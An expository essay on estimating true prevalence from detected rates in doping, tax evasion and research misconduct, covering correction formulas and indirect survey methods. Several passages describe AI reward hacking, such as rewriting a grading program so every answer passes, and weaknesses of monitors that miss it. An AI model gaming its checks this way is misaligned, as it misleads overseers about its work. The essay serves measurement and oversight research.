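# Gap between detected and true prevalence in doping, tax evasion and research misconduct, and what its measurement offers for hidden reward exploitation by AI

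## What detected rates can and cannot say about true rates

The gap between detected and true prevalence is the difference between how often inspectors find a behavior and how often it happens. It arises wherever people who break a rule also try not to get caught. Researchers have spent decades trying to measure it for doping in sport, tax evasion and research misconduct. AI developers now face a similar problem, because AI systems sometimes earn high scores by exploiting flaws in their tasks.

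Doping ordinarily means using banned drugs or methods to perform better. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) defines it more broadly. Its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists eleven kinds of violation that count as doping, from the presence of a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample to tampering with a test. International federations, national anti-doping organizations and major event organizers enforce the rules, mainly by collecting urine and blood for laboratories to analyze.

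Tax evasion is deliberately hiding income or inflating deductions to pay less tax than the law requires. Tax authorities, such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States, look for it by auditing returns. The best-known American figure is an amount of money, the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. It averaged $496 billion a year in 2014–2016, or 15% of the tax due, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

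US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering or omitting data so that the record is misleading) and plagiarism. Few laboratories face routine checks comparable to drug tests in sport. Universities investigate their own staff, usually after a complaint, and journals retract papers, often because an outside reader has noticed a duplicated image or an impossible statistic.

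An AI system exploits its reward when it scores well through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) describes a simple example based on the arithmetic game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The system can edit both the file that holds its solution and the file that holds the checking program, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the check to pass every answer. Developers look for such behavior with monitors, which are people, programs or other AI models that read a system's work and flag what looks suspicious.

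### Four quantities and one equation

True prevalence, π, is the share of a population of athletes, tax returns, researchers or AI runs (each run being one attempt by a system at one task) in which the behavior occurred, whether or not it was detected. The detected rate, r, is the share of examined cases that a test, audit or monitor flagged. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that an examined case is flagged when the behavior occurred, and the false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it is flagged when the behavior did not occur.

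Reports of the behavior come from two groups. A share π of the cases are real, and the examination picks up a fraction s of them. The remaining 1 − π are innocent, and the examination wrongly reports a fraction f of those. Hence

r = πs + (1 − π)f.

Subtracting f from both sides leaves r − f = π(s − f), and so

π = (r − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the pair who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Medical papers usually write it with specificity, which is 1 − f. The formula fails when s equals f. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a test that is equally likely to be positive for healthy and sick people gives no information about how many are sick.

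In a hypothetical random sample of athletes, 2% test positive for doping. If the test produces no false positives and detects half of the dopers, true prevalence is 4%. If it detects one doper in ten, true prevalence is 20%. The table also covers a test that gives a false positive for one innocent athlete in a hundred.

| Sensitivity | True prevalence if f = 0 | True prevalence if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
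| 90% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 11.1% |

All six entries fit the same detected rate of 2%. Even with f fixed at zero, that rate determines only the product of π and s, so an analyst can conclude only that neither number is below 2%. Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2012), in *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation*, make the general algebraic point that one equation cannot be solved for three unknowns. A larger sample does not help, since it only makes r more precise.

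Any estimate of π therefore needs either outside information about s and f or an approach that doesn't rely on detection. Detection controlled estimation, a method from tax research, infers sensitivity from differences between auditors. Anonymous surveys ask athletes whether they have doped instead of testing them.

Outside information has its own errors, which can make the corrected rate very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues correct the result of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had compared the test with a more reliable one and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the observed figure, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four fifths of the variance comes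 from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

In that example, the detected rate is too high, rather than too low as is usually expected. When a behavior is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce most of the reports, because it applies to a large innocent majority. Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive language models as monitors for reward exploitation and measured false-positive rates between 2.2% and 35.3%. The monitor with the lowest rate would flag about one run in 45 even if no system had exploited anything.

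If r falls below f, the formula returns a negative prevalence. Speybroeck and colleagues give the example of an observed rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which yields about −7% (they print −48%, an arithmetic slip). Sampling error can produce a negative value when the true rate is close to zero, but a clearly negative value means that the assumed error rates do not fit the population being tested.

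That misfit is common, because a test's sensitivity varies with the conditions in which it is used. Speybroeck and colleagues note that error rates can differ between the manufacturer's trials and the field because of factors such as the experience of laboratory staff and the presence of similar organisms. The sensitivity of AI monitors varies too. For the four strongest models with complete results, Quan and colleagues found sensitivity 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on two collections of long, tool-using runs than on the other material. The collections differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a developer who measured a monitor's sensitivity on short tasks and applied that figure to long ones would probably underestimate π.

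Trends in detected rates are as hard to interpret as levels. Lauritzen and Solheim (2024), in *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport*, report that the world's anti-doping bodies collected 35% more samples in 2019 than in 2012, while positive findings rose by only 6%. They suggest that more testing may have deterred athletes, which would mean a fall in π. A fall in s, or less careful choice of whom to test, would produce the same pattern. The positive rate rose for drugs that imitate erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. The figures in *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* work out to positives in 0.13% of analyses in 2015 and 0.22% in 2024. We can't tell from these counts how much of the rise came from wider use and how much from better tests.

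### Three ways a case goes missing

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 athletes dope. Testers pick 500 athletes at random, 50 of whom dope, and the test catches 10 of those 50. Two of the 10 escape any penalty. True prevalence is 10%, but the detected rate is 2% of athletes tested, and 0.8% of all athletes are sanctioned. Of the 92 dopers who escape sanction, 50 were never tested, 40 tested negative, and two tested positive but were not penalized.

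Testers often examine only a minority of athletes. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues report in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* that 1,841 athletes registered for the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu and 440 were biologically tested. Two of the 440 tested positive. Leaving athletes untested lowers the number caught, but it does not by itself distort the detected rate. If the 440 were chosen at random, they would be representative of the rest.

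Violations that an examination misses are harder to deal with, because they leave no record. Lauritzen and Solheim write that tests miss doping because some substances are detectable only for a short time, tests for others are weak, and athletes can predict when testers will come. They cite an estimate that uncovering all doping would require testing each athlete 16 to 50 times a year.

Repeated testing also makes it necessary to say whether a rate counts samples or athletes. In one of their examples, twenty athletes give two hundred samples in a year and one sample is positive. The detected rate is 0.5% of samples or 5% of athletes. Sensitivity has to match the unit. A test that catches a doper 10% of the time would catch 65% of dopers over ten tests if the tests were independent. But an athlete who knows how long a drug takes to clear can beat all ten in the same way, so the true figure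 may stay close to 10%.

Not every positive test that goes unpunished is a case of doping. SwimSwam's *World Anti-Doping Agency Publishes 2019 Testing and Sanctions Study* breaks down 2,701 positive findings from 2019. Officials had confirmed 1,535 as rule violations and dismissed 297 for medical reasons; 274 ended as "no case to answer", 49 brought no sanction, and 546 were still pending. The medical group, as WADA's *2019 ADRV Report* defines it, consists largely of athletes with valid permission to use the substance. For anyone estimating doping, those are false positives, although the laboratory made no error. The "no case to answer" group includes permitted ways of taking a drug, but also cases that failed because someone departed from the required procedure, and some of those athletes may well have doped.

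Sanctions can also come years after the doping. Of the 209 Russian cases in WADA's figures for 2023, 100 came from investigations rather than tests, and SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases* dates most of these to 2011–2015. Dividing a year's sanctions by that year's samples can therefore produce a rate that includes doping from the previous decade.

### When examiners choose whom to examine

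The correction formula converts a detected rate into the true prevalence among those examined. In enforcement, that group usually does not resemble the population, because inspectors with limited budgets look where they expect to find something. Lauritzen and Solheim recommend that anti-doping bodies use tip-offs, performance data and past results to target tests meant to catch dopers. They also want the statistics for these tests kept separate from those for tests meant to deter doping.

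Selective testing can greatly distort the detected rate. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 athletes, 100 belong to a high-risk group where 40% dope, and 5% of the other 900 dope, so true prevalence is 8.5%. With a flawless test, testers would report 40% if they examined only the high-risk group and 5% if they examined only the others. The Rogan–Gladen correction would change neither figure, because it adjusts only for test errors and this test makes none.

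Published rates can differ because of how much athletes dope or how they are tested. According to SwimSwam's account of the 2023 figures, 1.51% of tests in weightlifting led to a positive case, compared with 0.17% in football. Weightlifters may dope more, but the two sports may also differ in which athletes testers choose, when they test them, and how easily laboratories can detect the drugs that improve performance. Similarly, a developer who reads only the AI runs with surprisingly high scores learns only how common exploitation is among those runs.

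An analyst can sometimes repair the imbalance by weighting. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test. Edwards and colleagues weighted those who accepted to match the full group on age, education, drinking and exchanging sex for cash, and the observed rate moved only from 5.3% to 5.4%. Weighting can adjust only for recorded traits, which do not include an inspector's hunch, and it cannot make up for the absence of a group that had no chance of selection.

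Random selection avoids this difficulty. To estimate part of the tax gap, the IRS audits a random sample of returns, in which a return's chance of selection depends on characteristics such as self-employment. Because the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, it can audit some kinds of taxpayer more heavily and still produce an estimate for the whole population.

Selection can also bias estimates of a test's sensitivity. The obvious way to measure sensitivity is to try the test on known cases, which someone has already found. If hidden cases are harder to detect, the measured sensitivity will be too high, and the prevalence estimate corrected with it will be too low.

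### Intent, error and money

A detected rate also depends on whether the rule requires intent, and the four fields differ. In anti-doping law, a positive sample can be a violation without intent. Under the Code's strict liability rule, athletes are responsible for whatever enters their bodies, so a contaminated supplement produces the same violation as an injection, though the penalty may differ. Surveys of athletes often ask about something narrower. Ulrich and colleagues asked about knowingly breaking the rules in the past twelve months, so an athlete who tested positive because of a contaminated supplement could truthfully answer "no". Positive tests and such surveys therefore measure slightly different behaviors.

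The tax gap includes every unpaid dollar, whether the taxpayer lied, misread a form or ran out of cash, so it is not an estimate of evasion. The US definition of research misconduct excludes honest error, so investigators have to judge the researcher's state of mind. Quan and colleagues define reward exploitation as satisfying the scoring without completing the task, which requires no finding about intent. Their definition is broad, however, and covers both padding an answer with extra words and overwriting a grading program. Two studies that use different definitions will report different prevalences even if both detect everything they look for.

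The amount of income hidden from tax authorities also doesn't determine how many people hide it. If one taxpayer in a hundred hides $1 million, or all hundred hide $10,000 each, the missing income is the same, but the prevalence of evasion is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. GAO reports that the IRS raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion, a factor of about 1.9, to allow for what auditors miss. This doesn't justify multiplying the number of evaders by 1.9, because the missed dollars may belong largely to people whom the auditors had already caught hiding something else.

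## Randomized-response surveys of elite athletes

Athletes who dope have strong reasons to deny it, even in an anonymous survey. Indirect questioning tries to weaken those reasons by ensuring that no individual answer can be read as an admission. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reviews a German study in which 0.2% of athletes admitted doping when asked directly, while the estimate was 6.8% among those randomly assigned to indirect questioning. The higher figure is not necessarily closer to the truth, because indirect questions introduce errors of their own. The best-known doping survey has been disputed over such errors for years.

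### From Warner's design to the unrelated question

The statistician Stanley Warner published the first method of this kind, randomized response, in 1965. Suppose each athlete secretly rolls a die. Athletes who roll a one, two, three or four answer "Have you doped?", and those who roll a five or six answer "Have you never doped?" The researcher hears only "yes" or "no" and doesn't know which question the athlete answered.

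Let p be the probability of getting the first question and λ the share of all athletes who say "yes". Dopers say "yes" to the first question and non-dopers to the second, so

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p).

This is the equation for the detected rate again, with p as the sensitivity and 1 − p as the false-positive rate. A drug-testing laboratory has to estimate those two numbers, but here the researcher fixes them by choosing the die. Solving for π gives

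π = (λ − (1 − p))/(2p − 1).

If 400 of 1,000 athletes say "yes" and p is two thirds, the estimate is 20%. If p is one half, the formula gives no estimate, because athletes who have doped and those who haven't are equally likely to say "yes". A test whose sensitivity equals its false-positive rate is uninformative for the same reason.

Both of Warner's questions are about the forbidden behavior, and as Ulrich and colleagues point out, some people may suspect a trick that reveals their answer after all. In 1969 the statistician Bernard Greenberg and three co-authors replaced the second question with a harmless one whose answer is "yes" for a known share of people. This version is the unrelated question model. If half the population would say "yes" to the harmless question, then

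λ = pπ + (1 − p) × 0.5

and

π = (λ − (1 − p) × 0.5)/p.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

SE = √(λ(1 − λ)/(n p²)),

where n is the number of respondents. Warner's version has 2p − 1 where this one has p. With p at two thirds and a similar share of "yes" answers, the unrelated question therefore halves the standard error. Compared with a truthful answer to a direct question, it still costs precision, since only two thirds of the respondents supply any information about doping.

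### The surveys in Daegu and Doha

In 2011 WADA invited researchers to develop a survey that could measure doping among elite athletes. They tried it that year at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at the multi-sport Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Data collectors with tablet computers approached athletes around the athletes' villages, especially in the cafeterias. In Daegu they offered the survey in 21 languages. At each event, more than 93% of those approached agreed to take part. Ulrich and colleagues analyzed answers from 2,167 athletes, 1,202 in Daegu and 965 in Doha.

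Each athlete read instructions on a tablet to think of someone whose date of birth they knew, without naming the person. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete was to answer a harmless question about whether that person was born between January and June. If it fell on the 11th or later, the athlete was to answer the doping question. Both questions appeared on the same screen, above a single pair of "yes" and "no" buttons. Since 120 days a year fall in the first ten days of a month, the probability of getting the doping question was (365.25 − 120)/365.25, or 0.671.

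In Daegu about 45.7% of athletes pressed "yes". The estimate is then

π = (0.457 − 0.329 × 0.5)/0.671 = 0.436.

The same calculation can be done in head counts. Of the 1,202 athletes, about 395 should have received the birthday question, and about 198 of those should have said "yes". That leaves about 352 of the roughly 550 "yes" answers for the 807 athletes who received the doping question, or 43.6% of them. The study's *Appendix* (2017) rounds the share of "yes" answers to 45.8%, which would give 43.7%; the published figure fits a p of exactly two thirds. The standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, and Ulrich and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%. In Doha the estimate was 57.1%, with an interval of 52.4% to 61.8%.

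The survey design only partly protected the athletes. If 43.6% of the Daegu athletes had doped and everyone followed the instructions, about 80% of those who pressed "yes" were dopers, compared with 13% of those who pressed "no". No official could punish anyone on that basis, but a cautious athlete could still see that pressing "no" was safer.

Drug testers at the same events found far less doping. In Daegu, 2 of 440 athletes tested positive (0.5%), and in Doha, 24 of 670 did (3.6%). Part of the gap comes from timing. An athlete who took steroids in winter and stopped in time for the championships would truthfully answer "yes" in August and could test clean the same day. The comparison therefore suggests that a single test at a competition is weak evidence about the preceding year, but it doesn't measure how well a laboratory detects a drug that is still in the body.

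The results took nearly six years to appear in a journal because WADA and the international athletics federation had to agree on who could authorize publication, and later the federation and the researchers had to do the same. In the meantime, *The New York Times* reported some of the estimates in 2013, and a British parliamentary committee released a manuscript. The two headline figures are still cited. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 medical review, repeats both beside the rates of positive tests.

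### What happens when athletes ignore the instructions

The confidence intervals account for chance in who took part and who got which question, but not for non-compliance, meaning answers that break the survey's rules through caution, confusion or haste. Non-compliance changes the survey's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which the formula treats as known exactly.

Ulrich and colleagues examined more than a dozen kinds of non-compliance and found that most would make the estimate too low. Dopers might lie when they got the doping question. If a fifth of them did, the true rate in Daegu would be 54.6%. They might also switch to another relative, one born early in a month, so that they could answer the birthday question instead.

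Pressing "yes" without reading is different. Take an invented group in which 20% dope and one fifth of everyone, dopers and non-dopers alike, presses "yes" regardless. The other four fifths follow the rules, and 0.671 × 0.2 + 0.329 × 0.5, or 29.9%, of them say "yes". Overall,

λ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.299 = 0.439,

and the formula returns (0.439 − 0.1645)/0.671, or 41%. The estimate has doubled. Each automatic "yes" counts as about one and a quarter dopers, because the formula deducts the expected birthday answers and then scales up whatever remains. Other habits do less damage.

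| What one fifth of athletes do | Estimate when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions like everyone else | 20% |
| Press "yes" regardless | 41% |
| Press a button at random | 26% |
| Press "no" regardless | 11% |

There is good evidence that some athletes answered "yes" automatically. To reach the questions, athletes had to touch "yes" on two opening screens, and Ulrich and colleagues suspected that some who were in a hurry kept touching it. The tablets recorded response times, so the researchers removed the fastest athletes from the analysis a tenth at a time. The counts in the *Appendix* imply that about 81% of the fastest tenth pressed "yes" at both events. If those athletes had followed the instructions, about 96% of them would have been dopers, which is hard to believe.

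After the researchers dropped the fastest 30% or more of responses, the estimates settled at 30–31% for Daegu and 45–49% for Doha. They regard these as likely lower bounds, and the abstract's 43.6% and 57.1% are clearly less reliable. If the rate among the slower Daegu respondents holds for everyone surveyed there, about one athlete in eight pressing "yes" automatically would explain the whole drop from 43.6% to 31%.

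Whether 30% is a true lower bound depends on which athletes remained after the fast answers were removed. Removing them excludes athletes who rushed, but may keep those who answered slowly because they struggled with the instructions. Petróczi and colleagues raise another problem, which can arise even when athletes follow the instructions. In parts of Africa and Asia many births go unrecorded, and official forms often give 1 January as a substitute. An athlete who thinks of a relative with that date always goes to the birthday question and correctly answers "yes", which affects the estimate in the same way as an automatic "yes". Nobody recorded how many athletes chose such a relative, so the size of the effect is unknown.

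As a check on the method, the Doha survey used the same format to ask whether athletes had taken herbal, mineral or vitamin supplements in the past year. The estimate was 70.1%, or 63–65% without the athletes who answered fastest. An earlier meta-analysis of elite athletes had found similar rates, 69% for men and 71% for women. This is reassuring about athletes who might wrongly say "no", but it is a weaker check on automatic "yes" answers, which distort a high rate less than a low one. If a fifth of athletes press "yes" regardless, the estimate is 11 points too high when the true rate is 70% and 21 points too high when it is 20%. A question to which nearly every athlete must answer "no" would have been a better test for automatic "yes" answers. Petróczi and colleagues suggest asking competitors at an event whether they have retired from sport.

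### The single sample count

At both events the researchers also tried the single sample count, a method that Andrea Petróczi and others had introduced earlier in 2011. All 1,203 participants in Daegu answered both surveys, in random order. In Doha the software split the athletes between the two methods, and 954 of them were given the single sample count.

The athlete again thinks of a person with a known birthday, then reads five statements. Four are harmless, and each has a one-half probability of being true, such as the statement that the birthday falls in the second half of the year. The fifth is that the athlete has knowingly doped in the past twelve months. The athlete reports only how many of the five are true, choosing between "0 or 5", "1", "2", "3" and "4". Zero and five are combined because an answer of five alone would reveal doping. The athlete is never told to switch questions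 and never has to answer "yes".

Without doping, the average count should be 2. Every doper adds one, so if 30% of the population dope, the average should be 2.3. The format also has a built-in check. Non-dopers have a one in sixteen chance of a count of zero, and dopers have the same chance of a count of five, so 6.25% of athletes should choose "0 or 5" whatever the true prevalence.

In Daegu, 154 of 1,203 athletes (12.8%) chose "0 or 5", twice the expected share. If "0 or 5" is counted as zero, the average count was 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, which is too low even if nobody had doped. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the first analysis produced negative prevalence estimates, and that Petróczi and her co-workers put off publishing. Athletes had evidently reported too few true statements, so any estimate of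 prevalence now required a theory of why they had done so.

Petróczi and colleagues published their estimates in 2022. Their preferred model assumes that some athletes ignore the statements and pick at random from the three lowest options, while everyone else counts correctly. For Daegu, the estimates are 31.9% non-compliers and 21.2% doping (interval roughly 10% to 33%). For Doha, they are 9.9% non-compliers and 10.6% doping (interval about 2% to 19%).

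These estimates depend heavily on the chosen model. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2023) list the alternative models for Daegu in *Corrigendum*, and each puts doping at either zero or 1.3%. Their preferred model fitted the Daegu answers best. In Doha, a model with no doping fitted better than the preferred one, and the researchers set it aside because a complete absence seemed unlikely. That was reasonable, but it means a prior belief about doping influenced the choice of estimate.

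The supplement question gives the strongest reason for doubt. The same analysis found that 8.6% of athletes in Doha had used supplements in the past year, against 70.1% in the other survey. The software had assigned athletes to the two methods at random, so a real difference between the groups can't explain the gap. Petróczi and colleagues suggest that athletes misunderstood the question or used products that its wording left out. But they also report that about 37% of 653 athletes selected for drug tests had listed supplements, vitamins or herbal preparations on a form that covered only the previous few days, which is very hard to reconcile with a yearly rate of 8.6%.

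### Two explanations for the low counts

Ulrich and colleagues answered in 2023 with a different theory. Athletes had to keep a running total in their heads and enter it on another screen, without being able to tick off statements as they went. They may have forgotten some true statements, or left them out on purpose to keep the total low. The model assumes that every athlete tries to count but includes each true harmless statement only with a certain probability, estimated at 70–80%.

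On that reading, the same answers imply that 36.7% of athletes in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha had doped, and that 55.3% in Doha had used supplements. If athletes also left out a quarter of the true statements about doping and supplements, the three figures rise to 48.9%, 53.2% and about 73%, close to the original results of the unrelated question survey.

| Method | Doping, Daegu | Doping, Doha | Supplements, Doha |
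|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question, all athletes | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Unrelated question, without the fastest 30–50% | 30–31% | 45–49% | 63–65% |
| Single sample count, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Single sample count, Ulrich and colleagues | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |
| Drug tests at the event | 0.5% | 3.6% | – |

Statistical fit can't settle which theory is right. On Ulrich and colleagues' measure, where lower is better, the random-picking model scores 20.6 in Daegu and the forgetting model 35.0. In Doha the forgetting model fits better on both questions, scoring 6.3 and 10.6 against 15.5 and 18.7 for the random-picking model. With five answer options and two fitted quantities, statisticians would usually reject a model that scores above about 6, and all six scores exceed that. Probably some athletes forgot and others picked a low number, and neither model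 allows for the mixture.

Even a good fit would not have proved the random-picking model right. Ulrich and colleagues simulated answers from 1,000 athletes, 55% of whom doped and all of whom counted only three quarters of the statements that were true of them. The model fit those answers almost perfectly but estimated a doping rate of 11.2%, close to its estimate for Doha.

For the count survey's lower estimates to be right, something must have produced false "yes" answers in the unrelated question survey, even among the athletes who answered more slowly. In Daegu, a true rate of 21% would look like 31% if just one in ten of these slower athletes pressed "yes" regardless, or thought of a relative with a 1 January birthday. In Doha, about a third would have had to do so for 10.6% to look like 49%, and nearly half to explain the gap for supplements. Yet Petróczi and colleagues estimate with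 their own model that only about 10% of the Doha athletes who got the count survey broke its rules.

The higher estimates have a weakness too, because they require elite athletes to have missed between a fifth and a third of the true statements in a list of five, even though they typically spent around 40 seconds on it. They match the 2018 figures partly because they assume that athletes left out the doping statement as often as the birthday statements, which no one has measured. The figures they match, 43.6% and 57.1%, are also the ones that automatic "yes" answers had inflated.

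The 10.6% for Doha looks like the least credible number in the table, because the model behind it fails so badly on supplements. It also puts doping in Doha below doping in Daegu, while the drug tests and both versions of the other survey put it higher. The gap is narrower for Daegu, where defensible assumptions allow a true rate anywhere from about 20% to somewhat above 40%. Petróczi and colleagues favor the lower end, partly because a separate estimate from blood markers put blood doping among endurance athletes there at 18%. They don't claim that their method got it right, and they advise against reading either survey as the true prevalence.

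An earlier British study raised the same puzzle. Researchers surveyed club athletes with both methods, and according to Petróczi and colleagues, the unrelated question put past-year doping at 55.4% while the single sample count put it at 12.8%. For herbal supplements marketed as raising hormone levels, the two methods agreed, at 59.4% and 62.6%. It would be surprising if more than half of British club athletes doped, and the pattern is what we would expect if many of them had answered the birthday question instead of the sensitive one. That would pull every estimate towards 50%, but would hardly change one already near 60%. More reanalysis can't show whether this happened in Daegu. That would take experiments with people whose true answers the researcher knows.

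### The wider evidence

In *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026) pooled 55 estimates from 34 studies that put indirect questions to about 46,000 participants. For competitive athletes in samples covering several sports, they estimate that 14.1% had doped in the past year (95% interval 8.9–21.1%) and 22.6% at some point in their lives (14.3–33.1%). In samples from a single sport, the past-year estimate is 12.7% (5.6–24.5%). By comparison, about 1% of doping tests each year are positive.

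The pooled rates are well below the 2011 results, but they describe a different population. Many of the studies surveyed national, regional or university athletes, most of them in Europe, and Ulrich and colleagues argue that doping should be more common at a world championship. The meta-analysis can't test this because it had too few studies to separate elite athletes from other competitors.

Pooling doesn't remove the problem of non-compliance either. Only 13 of the studies estimated it, and in those it averaged 28.8%. Sagoe and colleagues gave more weight to estimates with narrow confidence intervals. This is standard and favors large samples and efficient designs, but it doesn't account for how many people ignored the instructions. Where studies reported separate totals for admitted dopers and for people who ignored the instructions, Sagoe and colleagues assumed that half of the second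 group had doped. For the 2011 data, the meta-analysis includes both the original unrelated-question results and Petróczi and colleagues' count estimates from the same events, but not the 2023 reanalysis.

*Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, a companion review by Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026), sorts the published estimates into five-point bands and looks for agreement across studies. It finds sufficient evidence for rates up to 25% and calls estimates near or above 50% inconclusive. It found no case of an entirely independent team reanalyzing another group's survey. Several members of the review team took part in the dispute over the 2011 data, as they acknowledge.

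The 25% mark describes where estimates cluster across all kinds of athletes, definitions and time periods. It is not an upper limit on doping, because studies can cluster at a low value when dopers everywhere tend to deny doping. The review is more convincing when it warns against the opposite error of assuming that the method with the most admissions must be the most accurate.

Some surveys still question athletes directly. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, a 2024 survey, asked American athletes about every category on WADA's list of banned substances and methods. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something on the list in the past year without a medical exemption, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. Only 2.9% reported using the substances or methods that the researchers consider most serious. The researchers conclude that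 most elite American athletes do not dope, which would be true even if half or more of the dopers had lied.

The American range just reaches the lower end of Sagoe and colleagues' interval for past-year doping. The difference could mean that indirect questions bring out some admissions that direct ones miss, that they produce some false ones, or that American athletes dope less than others. The press has been less cautious, and a 2025 news story cited in Petróczi and colleagues' review had a headline saying that one in five Commonwealth Games athletes had admitted to doping.

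## Experiments that check whether indirect questions bring out the truth

Indirect questions usually produce more admissions than direct ones. Survey researchers have mostly assumed that the method with the highest estimate is the most accurate, reasoning that people hide embarrassing behavior but never invent it. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, a review of 45 studies of one popular indirect method, found that 39 relied on this "more is better" assumption and only eight assessed the effect of non-compliance.

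The assumption amounts to setting the false-positive rate at zero. Suppose that 10% of a population has shoplifted and half of the shoplifters admit it when asked directly, so the survey reports 5%. With a reassuring indirect method, 80% of them admit it and the survey reports 8%. A confusing method produces no more admissions from shoplifters than the direct question, but it wrongly counts 5% of the innocent as shoplifters and reports 9.5%. Researchers would judge the confusing method better because its estimate is higher, although every admission it added is false. Its estimate is also closer to the true 10%, so even a researcher who knew the correct total could pick the wrong method. To avoid that mistake, researchers need to know individual respondents' true answers or ask a question that has the same true answer for nearly everyone.

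### The crosswise model and random answers

In the crosswise model, which statisticians proposed in 2008, the respondent sees two questions and reveals only whether the answers match. *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the respondent has ever been arrested and whether their mother was born in January, February or March. Respondents choose one option if both answers are "yes" or both are "no", and the other option if the answers differ. They don't have to roll a die, and neither option sounds like an admission.

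The estimate comes from Warner's formula, with p as the known share of people who would say "yes" to the birthday question and λ as the share whose two answers match. Now suppose that a fraction R of respondents ignore the instructions and choose at random. Half of them report a match, so

λ = (1 − R)[πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)] + R/2,

and the usual formula returns

estimate = (1 − R)π + R/2.

When some respondents answer at random, the estimate is a weighted average of the true rate and 50%. If 10% of people have been arrested and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 18%. If nobody has been arrested, it is 10%. Random answers don't change the estimate when the true rate is 50%, and they lower it when the true rate is higher.

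Most surveys ask about behavior that is both rare and embarrassing, so more honest answers and random answers both raise the estimate. Walzenbach and Hinz looked for behavior where the two would move the estimate in opposite directions, and tested two examples on residents of Konstanz, Germany. One was giving blood, which is rare but admirable, so some people falsely claim it and more honest answers should lower the estimate. Their earlier paper, *Pouring water into wine* (2019), reports that 11.1% claimed to have given blood in the past year when asked directly, and 18.1% under the crosswise model. Red Cross records suggest that the true figure was below 4%. If random answers explain the whole increase, between 18% and 31% of the crosswise group answered at random, depending on whether the direct answers or the records are closer to the truth.

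Crossing the street on a red light is common but frowned upon, so more honest answers should raise the estimate. But the estimate was 89.8% with a direct question and 88.7% with the crosswise model. Practice with crosswise questions didn't raise the estimate either. In one comparison, it was 94% among people new to them and 77% among those who had answered them in earlier years.

### Comparing answers with actual cheating

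Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave people a chance to cheat and then asked them about it. They recruited 6,505 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed data from 6,152. Each participant could win a $2 bonus in one of two dice games. In one, players won by rolling a six on a virtual die and reported the result themselves. The software recorded the roll, so the researchers knew who had lied. In the other, players privately predicted the roll and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could check individual predictions, but only one in six should be right by chance, so the share of reported wins above one in six gives the share who cheated. About 25% cheated in the prediction game and 5% in the game with recorded rolls.

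The survey then asked whether players had reported honestly. The researchers randomly assigned them to a direct question, the crosswise model, the unrelated question model or forced response. In the forced-response version, players secretly picked one of twelve boxes, each containing an instruction to answer truthfully, tick "yes" or tick "no".

An indirect answer doesn't show whether the person who gave it confessed, but Höglinger and Jann could apply each method's formula separately to cheaters and honest players. In the prediction game, they estimated the false-positive rate from players who said they had lost, since those players had no reason to lie. They assumed the same rate held for genuine winners. The table gives the results for that game.

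| Method | Cheaters who admitted it | Honest players counted as cheaters | Estimated cheating (true rate about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10% | about 0% | under 5% |
| Forced response | 9% | 0% or below | under 5% |
| Unrelated question | 15% | about 0% | under 5% |
| Crosswise model | 28% | 10.7% | about 15% |

In the last column, the crosswise model found the most cheating and came closest to the true rate, but about 8 of its 15 percentage points came from honest players wrongly counted as cheaters (10.7% of the three quarters who didn't cheat). The other two indirect methods avoided that error, but neither produced significantly more confessions than a direct question.

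The direct question did best in the game with recorded rolls, where about 70% of cheaters admitted cheating. The indirect methods drew fewer confessions, although the differences could be due to chance. The crosswise model counted 11.9% of honest players as cheaters, and its estimate was more than twice the true rate. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheaters expected the software to expose a lie if they were asked directly, but felt safe lying when asked indirectly.

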